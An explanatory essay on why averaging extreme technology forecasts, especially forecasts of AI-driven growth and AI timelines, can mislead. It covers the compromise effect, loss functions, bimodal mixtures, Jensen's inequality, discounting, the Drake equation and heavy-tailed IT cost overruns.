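# Splitting the difference between extreme forecasts of technology: when it fails and when it works

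## What splitting the difference means

Splitting the difference means settling on a point between two opposed views because it lies between them. In bargaining, a buyer and a seller who are $100 apart can each give up $50 and close the deal. People do the same with forecasts. Suppose one forecaster expects artificial intelligence (AI) to transform the economy within a few years, while another expects ordinary change over decades. A listener who can't tell which is right may settle on something in between, such as a fairly big change in about fifteen years. That can be a good answer, but in some cases both forecasters would have ruled it out.

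Real forecasters do disagree this widely. In April 2025 two small groups of writers published *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, and they later set out their disagreement together in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, perhaps reaching superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The other group expects gradual, year-on-year improvement, as with earlier technologies. Such disagreements may take a long time to resolve. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that AI insiders and economists remain far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

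*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years 2026 to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change from AI. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) gives the growth rates in those scenarios as 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. A cautious forecaster might expect 2.4% and a bold one 15.4%.

### Estimates, probabilities and actions

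The listener could split the difference between two estimates of a quantity, such as annual economic growth. Halfway between 2.4% and 15.4% is 8.9%. But the result depends on whether the listener averages the growth rates or the sizes of the economy they produce. After ten years, the economy would be 1.27 times its present size at the lower rate and 4.19 times at the higher rate, and halfway between those sizes is 2.73. Ten years of growth at 8.9% would make the economy only 2.35 times its present size.

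The listener could instead split the difference between probabilities. If the bold forecaster gives a 90% chance of growth above 10% a year, and the cautious one gives a 10% chance, the listener says 50%.

Or the listener could split the difference between two actions. The bold forecaster wants the government to spend $10 billion on retraining workers, the cautious one wants it to spend nothing, and the listener votes for $5 billion. Whether half the money does half the good depends on the programme.

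These meanings are easy to confuse, but they can lead to different decisions. For example, one listener, Ana, splits the estimate and is confident that growth will be close to 8.9%. Another, Ben, splits the probability, giving a 50% chance to 2.4% and a 50% chance to 15.4%. Both would give 8.9% as their average forecast. But a ticket that pays $100 if growth lands between 7% and 11% is worth nearly $100 to Ana and nothing to Ben, who sees no chance of growth in that range.

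They also learn different things from the same result. If growth comes in at 3%, Ben more or less only has to drop the bold forecast, whereas Ana has to explain why her central expectation failed. So "it's fifty-fifty" and "it will be something in the middle" are different beliefs, and a person who holds one has reason to reject the other.

### Distributions and their middles

Real forecasters seldom assign all their probability to one number. Suppose only three growth rates are possible and the listener weights the two forecasters' views equally.

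| Growth rate | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | Listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| 15% | 0% | 50% | 25% |

Each column of probabilities is a distribution, which gives the probability of every possible outcome. The listener's column is also a mixture, which is a weighted average of several distributions. Here each weight is one half, so the 5% row is half of 20% plus half of 50%, or 35%.

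"The middle view" of the listener's distribution could mean any of four numbers. The mode, the most probable rate, is 2%. The median, the rate at which the running total of probability passes half, is 5%, because the lowest rate has a probability of 40% and the next adds 35%. The mean, the probability-weighted average, is 0.40 × 2 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.25 × 15, or 6.3%. The point halfway between the lowest and highest rates is 8.5%.

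A median also does not show how opinions are spread around it. Korinek and colleagues surveyed US adults and found that the median respondent's answers fitted the substantial scenario, though views varied widely. That median could come from most people being near the middle or from two opposing camps with a few people between them.

Expected value is calculated like the mean, but with the value of each outcome in place of the growth rate. An investment might earn a firm $10 million if growth is 15% and lose it $2 million otherwise. With the listener's probabilities, its expected value is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2, or a gain of $1 million, although the median result is a loss of $2 million.

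Now suppose both forecasters are more confident. The cautious one puts 90% on growth of 2% and 10% on 5%, while the bold one puts 10% on 5% and 90% on 15%. The half-and-half mixture then puts 45% on 2%, 10% on 5% and 45% on 15%. This distribution is two-peaked (bimodal), meaning it has two separate regions of high probability with a less probable region between them. Its mean, 8.15%, falls in that middle region. The earlier mixture had no such region, so disagreement alone doesn't produce two peaks. The forecasts must also be far apart relative to each forecaster's uncertainty.

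A heavy-tailed distribution causes a different problem. Its extreme values are rare but still likely enough to account for much of the average or the risk. Suppose 99 of 100 small ventures return $1 each and one returns $1,000. The mean return is $10.99, the median is $1, and one venture accounts for 91% of the total. In a group of 100 people, by contrast, the tallest person barely changes the average height.

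### The argument to moderation

Logicians call the inference that a position is right because it lies between two others an "argument to moderation". If a computer would sell for $800 and someone offers $1 for it, the fair price isn't $400.50. A middle position may well be right, and people often have good reasons for holding one, but the fact that it lies between two rivals isn't a good reason.

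A more extreme high forecast raises the midpoint. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects predictions from AI insiders. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of about 10–15% growth a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote of 30% and beyond. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as 100% growth a year. If we pair the cautious 2.4% with 15%, 30% and 100% in turn, the midpoint rises from 8.7% to 16.2% to 51.2%, even though we have learned nothing new about the economy, only that some people are more optimistic than others.

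(An informed person's opinion is some evidence, of course, and averaging several people's estimates often reduces error because their mistakes partly cancel. That is a reason one can check, and it doesn't depend on the middle being special.)

Moll and Imas end up between the camps. They expect AI's abilities to keep exploding, but think annual growth of 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline than 10% or more for the next 10 to 15 years, because new abilities take a long and variable time to show up in output. They could be wrong about the lags. But unlike a bare midpoint, their estimate rests on a claim about how economies grow, which critics can dispute.

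A defence of what Quartz called "the boring middle" on AI is more mixed. One argument is that extreme stories help companies raise money and escape oversight, which may be true but doesn't settle how likely the extremes are. The better argument is that planning mainly for ordinary change can leave room for preparing against rare disasters. Regulators already test banks against crises that may never come, and cities write building codes for earthquakes that may be decades away.

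Some people call the argument to moderation the "golden mean fallacy", but the name is unfair to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he described virtues of character as means between an excess and a deficiency, such as courage, which lies between rashness and cowardice. He was writing about how to feel and act, not about how to weigh two people's claims of fact. He also didn't mean the arithmetic midpoint. He wrote that if ten pounds of food is too much for an athlete and two pounds too little, the trainer won't automatically order six, since that may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. For Aristotle, excess and deficiency are departures from the right amount, whereas someone splitting the difference between two forecasts starts from the extremes and hopes to reach the truth.

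### Why people choose the middle

Splitting the difference makes some sense for someone who mainly wants to avoid a very large error. If growth will be either 2.4% or 15.4%, a guess of 8.9% will be off by 6.5 points either way, while a guess at either extreme could be off by 13.

People also favour middle options when no forecast is involved. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted that a product would gain buyers merely by becoming the middle one on offer, and named this the compromise effect. He asked 372 students to choose among products that differed on two attributes, such as a calculator's number of functions and its chance of needing repair. Different versions of the questionnaire put the same product at the edge or in the middle of the range. A calculator with 16 functions and a 3% chance of repair received 26% of choices at the edge and 48% in the middle. Across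 five kinds of product, being in the middle raised a product's share of choices by 17.5 percentage points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

An extreme option can shift people's choices even when it is unavailable. In one study, students chose between a battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. When the list also showed an unavailable 16-hour battery, 60% chose the 14-hour one. When it showed an unavailable 10-hour battery instead, 34% did.

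In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) repeated the test with pictures and prices of real cameras. When 106 people chose between models at $169.99 and $239.99, they divided evenly. Another 115 people could also choose a model at $469.99. Of these, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. The result held when everyone looked over the same five cameras before choosing, which suggests that people weren't just treating the most expensive camera as information about the market. Simonson and Tversky explained the result by extending loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Compared with the other options, an extreme option has one large advantage and one large disadvantage, while the middle option has only small ones. The middle option is therefore more attractive if disadvantages count for more than advantages.

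They also found that people avoid some extremes more than others. When three cassette players were offered, 9% of participants chose the cheapest, 48% the middle one and 43% the most expensive, though the cheapest and most expensive had been about equally popular when only those two were offered. Participants avoided the lowest quality but didn't much mind the highest price.

Later tests have also found the effect, at varying strength. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) pooled 142 experimental observations and found that people reliably favour middle options, but the size of the effect varied greatly with the method. An earlier analysis of 83 cases, *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011), found no significant difference between undergraduates and other people, so the heavy use of students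 in experiments probably doesn't explain the effect. *How durable are compromise effects?* (Lichters, Müller and colleagues, 2016) found the effect for durable goods even with real brands, real payments and the option of buying nothing. The effect looks smaller outside the laboratory. *The Compromise Effect in Action* (Pinger, Ruhmer-Krell and Schumacher, 2016) studied orders at a restaurant and found that dishes or drinks that became a middle option after a menu change gained 5% in market share on average.

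People may be more drawn to the middle option when they are with others. Simonson suspected that people pick it partly because it is safe to defend in front of others. His pilot study, with 147 students, found a stronger effect among those who expected to justify their choices, but the main study found almost no difference. The restaurant data give the idea some support, since the effect was especially strong in groups and statistically insignificant for people eating alone.

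These experiments tested shopping choices, such as which camera to buy, so applying them to forecasts requires an inference. Choices between gambles are a little closer to forecasts, and the effect looks weaker there. *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* reports that extreme options swayed choices less than plainly inferior ones did. Still, a listener with two forecasts and no way to judge them would probably be affected. Whether an option looks extreme also depends on the other options. In nine studies with 9,671 participants, *Seemingly More Extreme* found that people choose objectively more extreme options from larger sets, because an option no longer looks extreme when there are others like it. A forecast of 15% growth may likewise look less extreme beside a forecast of 100%.

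### The false dilemma

The opposite mistake is the false dilemma, which means insisting that only two options exist when there are others. It often starts from confusing contraries with contradictories. "Growth will exceed 10%" and "growth will not exceed 10%" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "Growth will be 2.4%" and "growth will be 15.4%" are contraries, which can't both be true but can both be false. When two confident camps debate, contraries look like contradictories, and every failure of one side seems to prove the other right.

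*the future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about AI and farm animals, openly takes an either/or view. Either AI progress slows, because it hits a wall or people choose to stop, or superintelligent AI makes the world radically strange. The post rejects any middle future in which transformative AI arrives and factory farming persists. Some questions do have only two plausible answers, so an either/or claim is a false dilemma only if a plausible third outcome exists. Moll and Imas describe a candidate, at least for the economy, in which AI becomes enormously more capable while growth is 4–5% a year. Anyone who holds that there are only two possible futures has to show why that combination can't last.

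## What is lost when one middle number replaces a distribution

Suppose a forecaster believes a technology will arrive in either 3 years or 23, with equal probability. A client needs a single date for a plan. The mean is year 13, but the forecaster is sure the technology won't arrive then. Whether 13 is a good answer anyway depends on what the client would lose by being wrong.

### The best forecast depends on the cost of error

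A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecast error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which point forecast (a single number) has the lowest expected loss under each of the common loss functions.

If the penalty for an error is its square, so that missing by 20 years counts four times as much as missing by 10, the best forecast is the mean. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best forecast is the median. If a client accepts any forecast within a set distance of the truth and treats all misses alike, the best forecast is the midpoint of the interval of that reach that holds the most probability. As the client demands closer hits, that midpoint approaches the mode. If missing in one direction is worse than missing in the other, the best forecast is a quantile other than the median, meaning a value with more or less than half of the probability below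 it.

The last column of the table below applies to a hypothetical firm that must refit its factories before the technology arrives. The firm loses $3 million for each year it is unprepared after the technology arrives and $1 million for each year it is ready too soon.

| Forecast | Average squared error | Average error | Chance of being within 2 years | Firm's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
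| Year 3 | 200 | 10 years | 50% | $10 million |
| Year 8 | 125 | 10 years | 0% | $15 million |
| Year 13 | 100 | 10 years | 0% | $20 million |
| Year 23 | 200 | 10 years | 50% | $30 million |

Suppose a technology is equally likely to arrive in year 3 or year 23. The average squared error of a forecast of year x is then (x − 13)² + 100, which is smallest at year 13. The average absolute error is the same for every forecast from year 3 to year 23, because moving the forecast a year later within that range adds a year to the error if the technology comes early and removes a year if it comes late. A forecast of year 13 is always ten years off, while a forecast of either year 3 or year 23 has an even chance of being exactly right.

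The firm should plan for year 3. One year unprepared costs it as much as three years of being ready too soon, so in general it should plan for the earliest year by which the technology has at least a 25% chance of having arrived. Here that is year 3, when the chance is already 50%. Year 13 suits a client who most wants to avoid large errors, but it would cost this firm twice as much as year 3.

Forecasters often don't know which rule will be used to score their forecasts. Gneiting reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals and found that researchers mostly used squared error. Businesses leaned towards absolute percentage error, which divides the error by the actual outcome. In three surveys published between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

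Gneiting also simulated a contest to show how much the scoring rule matters. Three forecasters predicted the value of a volatile asset on 100,000 successive days. A statistician, who knew the process behind the values, gave the true mean each day. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician won on squared error, scoring 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61 and the optimist's 22.73 (lower is better). But the pessimist narrowly won on absolute error, with 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97, and won by a wide margin on percentage error. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast instead of the outcome, the optimist won.

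The statistician lost those contests by giving the mean under scoring rules that favour other numbers. The asset's value was usually low and occasionally very high, so its median was less than half its mean. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge but chose the best number for each rule, scored 0.86 on absolute error and beat everyone. Gneiting concluded that people who want a point forecast should either announce the scoring rule beforehand or name the feature of the distribution they want, such as the mean. If they ask only for a "best prediction", one forecaster may give the mean and another the median.

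People often describe their uncertainty with a range, from a value they think is only 10% likely to be too high to a value only 10% likely to be too low, and a listener may take the middle of that range as the forecast. No loss function can make that midpoint the best forecast for every distribution. If a number is best for two distributions, it must also be best for a half-and-half mixture of them, because the expected loss under the mixture is the average of the two expected losses. Range midpoints don't meet this requirement. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance to zero growth and an 85% chance to 10% growth. Her range runs from 0% to 10%, so its midpoint is 5%. Another forecaster is certain of 5% growth. Their mixture gives a 7.5% chance to zero growth, 50% to 5% growth and 42.5% to 10% growth, so its range runs from 5% to 10% and its midpoint is 7.5%. A client who pays forecasters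 by their accuracy therefore can't design a payment rule that always makes the midpoint of their true range their best answer. Gneiting proved the same for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

### When two camps make two peaks

Suppose each camp's forecast is a normal distribution, or bell curve, and both have the same standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around the mean. If a listener weights the camps equally, the mixture has two peaks only when the means are more than two standard deviations apart.

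The reason lies in the shape of the bell curve. Within one standard deviation of its mean it bends downwards, like a dome. Further out it bends upwards, like the foot of a hill. At the point halfway between the two means, one curve is falling exactly as fast as the other is rising, so their slopes cancel and only the bends matter. If the halfway point is less than one standard deviation from each mean, both curves bend downwards there and their sum has a peak. If it is more than one standard deviation from each, both curves bend upwards and their sum has a dip. (In symbols, the bend at distance d from the mean has the sign of d²/σ² − 1, where σ is the standard deviation.)

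The cautious and bold growth rates, 2.4% and 15.4%, are 13 points apart. If a listener trusts both camps equally, a mixture of forecasts centred on these rates has two peaks when each camp's standard deviation is below 6.5 points. With a standard deviation of 3 points, growth near 8.9% is only about a fifth as probable as growth near either camp's rate. With 5 points, it is 83% as probable as growth at the peaks. With 7 points, the dip disappears and 8.9% becomes the most probable rate. If the listener trusts one camp more than the other, the camps must be further apart to produce two peaks at the same standard deviation.

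So when two camps disagree, the midpoint can still be the most likely single value if each camp is unsure enough, but growth may be unlikely to land near it. Even with a standard deviation of 7 points, the chance that growth lands within two points of the 8.9% midpoint is only about 15%.

### One peak and a long tail

Forecasts of when AI will transform the world, known in the field as timelines, mostly have a single peak. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because too many informed people disagree for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. Many people seen as champions of one date are themselves very uncertain.

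Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of short timelines. Ord used Kokotajlo's published distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most probable year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves a 10% chance on either side, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. The distribution put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on all later terms.

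This distribution has no dip in the middle, yet no single year describes it well. Someone who hears "2028" won't guess that Kokotajlo thought arrival by then unlikely. Ord suggests that "about four years" will probably make people think of three to five, and they won't realize there was a 10% chance of waiting more than 25 years. He thinks a sensible policy maker would sum up the full distribution by saying they have no idea when it will happen, perhaps next year or perhaps six presidential terms from now. He admits that this summary understates how much information the distribution contains, but prefers it to a single year.

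He also suspects that some of the quarrel over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, while another stresses that 10 to 20 years is more likely than just a few. Both statements are true on Ord's own distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. (He was forecasting AI powerful enough to take over the world if it had the wrong goals, which is a somewhat different milestone from Kokotajlo's.)

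Newspapers have already made the kind of mistake he describes. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) complained about coverage in the Guardian, the Independent and other outlets. Several had compared the most probable year in the group's old forecast with a median from its new one, which made the change look larger than it was. When the group's *AI 2027* scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AI on a par with top experts was already 2028, not 2027, and it had since moved to the end of 2030. Some newspapers also credited Kokotajlo with a date that the group's website had calculated from the estimates of his co-author Eli Lifland. The group accepted part of the blame, since it hadn't reported its old medians prominently. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they had tried to give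 the timing they thought most likely, but that one could debate whether that meant the median or the mode.

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for expert-level AI forward by about a year and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made the group's dates conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The group hadn't previously settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, so its older and newer dates may rest on different assumptions.

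By November they had become much more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given a 50% chance of this before 2029. They changed their minds after METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it.

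This weakens Ord's example more than his argument. Kokotajlo's distribution has changed since Ord described it, and good evidence should narrow a forecast. But a listener who had planned everything around 2030 would have had to replan within the year. If they had considered the whole distribution, they would already have made some preparations for 2027.

A distribution is useful for planning even without a consensus date. Ord considered whether to start a book, which takes about five years to have real influence. He estimated about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI would arrive before then, so the project kept roughly 80% of its value. If he had used only the date 2038, he would have expected no loss. But the distribution alone doesn't determine how to divide one's effort. If early arrival is more dangerous, or leaves fewer people working on the problem, it may deserve more attention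 than its probability alone would justify.

### Compounding and Jensen's inequality

The AI Futures Project's dates come partly from a model with many uncertain inputs. The group warns that setting every input to its median sometimes gives a date significantly different from the median of many simulations that draw the inputs at random.

For a simpler case, suppose an economy will grow for 25 years at either 2% or 20% a year, with equal odds. It ends up 1.64 times its present size at 2% and 95.4 times at 20%. The expected size is the average of the two, or about 48.5 times today's. But a forecaster who averages the rates first gets 11%, and 25 years of growth at 11% makes the economy only 13.6 times as large.

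After one year, the expected size of the economy is 1.11 times the original by either method. After two years, the economy is 1.0404 times its original size at 2% growth or 1.44 times at 20%, an average of 1.2402, while two years at 11% give 1.2321. The average is higher because the 20% case applies its fast growth to a larger base in the second year, and the smaller base in the 2% case doesn't fully offset that.

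The general rule is Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, so that a straight line between any two points on the graph lies on or above it. For a convex function, the average of the results is at least as large as the result of the average input. With two equally likely inputs, the average result is the midpoint of that line, and the result of the average input is the point on the curve directly below. Final size is a convex function of the growth rate when growth compounds for more than a year, which is why averaging 2.4% and 15.4% gave a smaller economy than averaging the sizes those rates produce. For a function that curves downwards, the inequality is reversed.

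The steady growth rate that would produce the expected size gets closer to the fast case as the period gets longer. In this example, it is 11% over one year, 14.0% over 10 years, 16.8% over 25 and 19.2% over 100. The right "average growth rate" therefore depends on how long the growth will last.

The economy won't be close to either 48.5 or 13.6 times today's size, and which number is more useful depends on the purpose. 48.5 suits a government that will collect a fixed share of output and cares about its average revenue. It suits a household badly if each doubling of income adds the same amount to the household's welfare. That household should average the logarithms of the two sizes, which makes the gamble worth the same to it as certain growth to 12.5 times today's size, less than even 13.6.

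### Averaging discount rates

The same arithmetic has affected public policy through the discount rate, the annual rate at which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. Small differences in this rate compound over long periods, so a pound due in 100 years is worth about fifty times as much today at a rate of 1% as at 5%.

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be a century from now. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued for averaging the discount factors that the plausible rates imply, rather than the rates themselves. A discount factor is the present value of one pound (or dollar) due at a given date. At a constant rate r, it is e^(−rt) after t years, where e is about 2.718.

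Suppose the discount rate will turn out to be either 1% or 7%, with equal odds, and a project will pay £1 million in 100 years. That payment is worth about £368,000 today at 1% and about £900 at 7%, so its expected present value is about £184,000. Using the average rate of 4% gives about £18,000, a tenth as much. The single rate that gives the right value is about 1.7%.

Nearly all of the £184,000 comes from the low-rate case, and Weitzman proved that the lowest rate always dominates the expected present value eventually. Each scenario contributes its probability times its discount factor. Any other scenario's contribution shrinks relative to that of the lowest-rate scenario by the factor e^(−gt), where g is the gap between the two rates and t is the time in years. Over a long enough time this factor tends to zero, however improbable the lowest rate was. If the 1% rate has only a 1% chance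 and the 7% rate has 99%, the 1% scenario still supplies more than half of the expected present value of any payment more than about 77 years away. Low discount rates dominate the present value of distant payments because higher rates leave little of it, whereas high growth rates dominate the expected size of a distant economy.

The proof holds only if the uncertainty about rates persists. If rates reliably drift back to a known long-run average, the result fails for the very distant future. Weitzman also assumed that the investment is small compared with the world economy and that its payoff isn't tied to how well the economy does.

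In 2001 Weitzman asked economists what discount rate they would use for projects to limit climate change. The 2,160 responses ranged from −3% to 27%. When he averaged the corresponding discount factors, the resulting rate fell steeply with time. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively Gamma Discounting*, recalculated it as 4.00% for one year, 3.29% for 30 years, 2.41% for 100 and 1.27% for 400. They note that the survey strongly influenced policy, and that the British, French, Norwegian and Danish governments had all come to recommend lower rates for longer periods.

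But Freeman and Groom objected that the right way to combine the answers depends on why the economists differed, and that Weitzman's question left this unclear. Some may have given an ethical opinion about how much weight future people deserve, while others may have been predicting future interest rates. Asking 100 people how tall a tower is helps you find its height, but asking them how tall it should be only gives you a better picture of their disagreement.

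If the answers were ethical opinions, asking more people wouldn't remove the spread, and something like Weitzman's falling rate may be defensible. Freeman and Groom still call it contentious because majority voting, for example, could lead to the median rate instead. If the answers were predictions of one true rate, the experts' errors partly cancel. If n experts make independent, unbiased errors with standard deviation σ, the rate for a payment in H years is the experts' average minus ½σ²H/n. With a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, the 100-year rate would be about 3.1 points below the average for one expert but only 0.03 points below it for a hundred.

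Economists read the same papers and share many assumptions, so their errors aren't independent. Freeman and Groom allowed for this by assuming that the whole survey held only as much information as 12 independent experts would provide. Even then, the 400-year rate stayed at 72% of the short-term rate, whereas under Weitzman's method it fell to 32%. The estimated damage from emitting one more ton of carbon was $5.35 on the forecasting interpretation and $15.93 on Weitzman's. The estimated benefits of High Speed 2, a British railway project, were £12.9 billion on the forecasting interpretation and £21.0 billion on Weitzman's.

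The economists' average answer was about 4% on either interpretation, so a government can't tell from that number alone which estimate to use. It can't tell from the survey either, because the survey had no question about how people reached their answers. The forecasting calculation also wouldn't cancel a bias that all the experts share, however many of them replied.

*Discounting Disentangled*, a later survey that Freeman and Groom worked on, asked experts about each component of the discount rate separately. The experts disagreed about methods and exact values, but more than three-quarters found the median rate of 2% acceptable. The median had such wide support because the survey asked whether the rate was acceptable, and an expert can accept a rate without believing it is correct.

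### Multiplying uncertain factors

Forecasts often multiply several uncertain numbers, and using a middle guess for each can make the answer badly overconfident. One example comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. People who share his puzzlement often use the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation, the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most users enter one best guess for each factor.

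In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) began with a simplified example in which nine factors are multiplied together to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that implies about 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance of there being none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when they drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy had no intelligent life 21.45% of the time.

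Because the nine factors are independent, multiplying the middle guesses gives the correct expected number of stars with intelligent life, 100. But this leaves out the spread. A few small factors are enough to make the product tiny, and the median number of such stars is about 9.

Jensen's inequality explains why the chance of an empty galaxy is so much higher than the mean number of civilisations suggests. If the expected number is N, the chance of having none is about e^(−N), which has the same form as Weitzman's discount factor. When N is uncertain, the chance is the average of e^(−N) over the possible values of N, and the low values account for nearly all of that average, just as the low discount rates did.

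Sandberg and colleagues then turned to the real equation, for which published estimates of the number of civilisations ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. They repeatedly picked one published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values together. The resulting distribution had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but it also gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Most of the published estimates, taken individually, implied that this was practically impossible.

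In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox", Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimated the number of civilisations in our galaxy using distributions based on their own reading of the science. The mean was 27 million and the median was 0.32. A reader given only one of these numbers would expect a crowded galaxy from the mean or an empty one from the median. The full distribution gave a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

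Most of this uncertainty comes from the origin of life. They allowed the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet to vary around a median of one origin per planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. Life begins on nearly every suitable planet if the rate is much higher than the median, and on almost none if it is much lower. The mean fraction of planets with life is about one half, but on these assumptions there is a roughly 98% chance that the true fraction is either below 1% or above 99%, which is the same problem as in the 3-or-23-year example. As a result, the number of civilisations roughly follows a mixture of two bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

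Fifty orders of magnitude is a judgement, and a critic could reasonably think it too wide, but much of the result holds under other choices. Raising the typical rate at which life begins by ten orders of magnitude changed little. Setting every other factor to the most optimistic published value still left a 41% chance of being alone in the galaxy. The 30% from the published estimates didn't depend on this judgement about the origin of life. The calculation mostly treated the factors as independent, but two cases where events might link them, such as life spreading from one planet to another, had only a modest effect.

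## Averages when rare extremes dominate

Sandberg and colleagues could calculate the mean number of civilisations because they had chosen the whole distribution. Most forecasters have only a record of past cases and use its average to estimate what to expect. A few dozen cases are enough for human height, but even a million are too few for some heavy-tailed quantities.

### Power laws

The standard model of a heavy tail is the power law. A quantity X follows a power law above a minimum value m if the chance that it exceeds x is

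P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Statisticians call this chance, as a function of x, the survival function, and they call α the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. If α is 1, doubling x halves the chance, however large x already is. On a bell curve, each doubling of the distance above the mean reduces the chance by a larger factor than the last. The chance of landing more than two standard deviations above the mean is about 1 in 44, more than four about 1 in 32,000, and more than eight about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion.

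The median of a power law is m × 2^(1/α). The mean is m × α/(α − 1) if α is greater than 1.

If the minimum is 1 and the exponent is 1.1, the median is about 1.9 and the mean is 11. Only about 7% of draws exceed the mean, and the top 1% of draws account for about two thirds of the total. Splitting the difference between the median and the mean gives 6.4, which is neither a typical draw nor the long-run average.

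An estimate of the mean from a sample will usually be too low. Values above 534 turn up once in 1,000 draws on average, yet they supply 53% of the mean. A sample of 1,000 draws has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and its expected average is then only 5.1. Another sample might contain a single value of 50,000, which adds 50 to the average. These rare overshoots balance the common undershoots, so the sample average is unbiased, but roughly nine samples in ten fall below the true mean of 11. Extra data help slowly, since even with a million draws, values so large that only one is expected supply 28% of the mean.

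If the exponent is 1 or less, the mean is not finite. The possible values can be divided into bands from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Each band contains values twice as large as the band before it, but its probability is smaller by a factor of 2^α. With an exponent of 1.1, each band contributes about 7% less to the mean than the one before, and the contributions add up to a mean of 11. With an exponent of 1, every band contributes the same amount, and since the bands never end, the sum has no limit. With an exponent below 1, each band contributes more than the one before. The median is still finite, and at an exponent of 0.5 it is 4.

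Real losses and gains always have some upper limit, so they always have a mean. But when the exponent is 1 or less, that mean depends mostly on where the limit lies, and we can learn very little about that limit from ordinary cases.

### Heavy tails in technology

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 information technology projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies and the rest from firms. The ratio of actual to estimated cost was available for 4,677 of the projects, and its median was 1.0 and its mean 1.8. The highest ratio was 280, for a workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

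The estimates were typically "most likely" figures, and pretty good ones. But an organisation that ran many projects of similar size and set aside only the most likely cost of each would have spent about 80% more than it planned.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2023, *Author's clarification*) reported that 1,870 projects went over budget and that 495 of them, about 11% of the whole sample, cost more than twice the estimate. A power law fitted the data well above twice the estimate. Their published exponent of 2.3 is for the probability density, which falls faster than the survival function by one power of x, so the tail exponent as defined above is 1.3. On the fitted curve, projects that cost more than twice their estimate have a median cost of 3.4 times the estimate and a mean of 8.7 times, so this 11% of projects accounts for about half of the overall average ratio of cost to estimate,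 which is 1.8.

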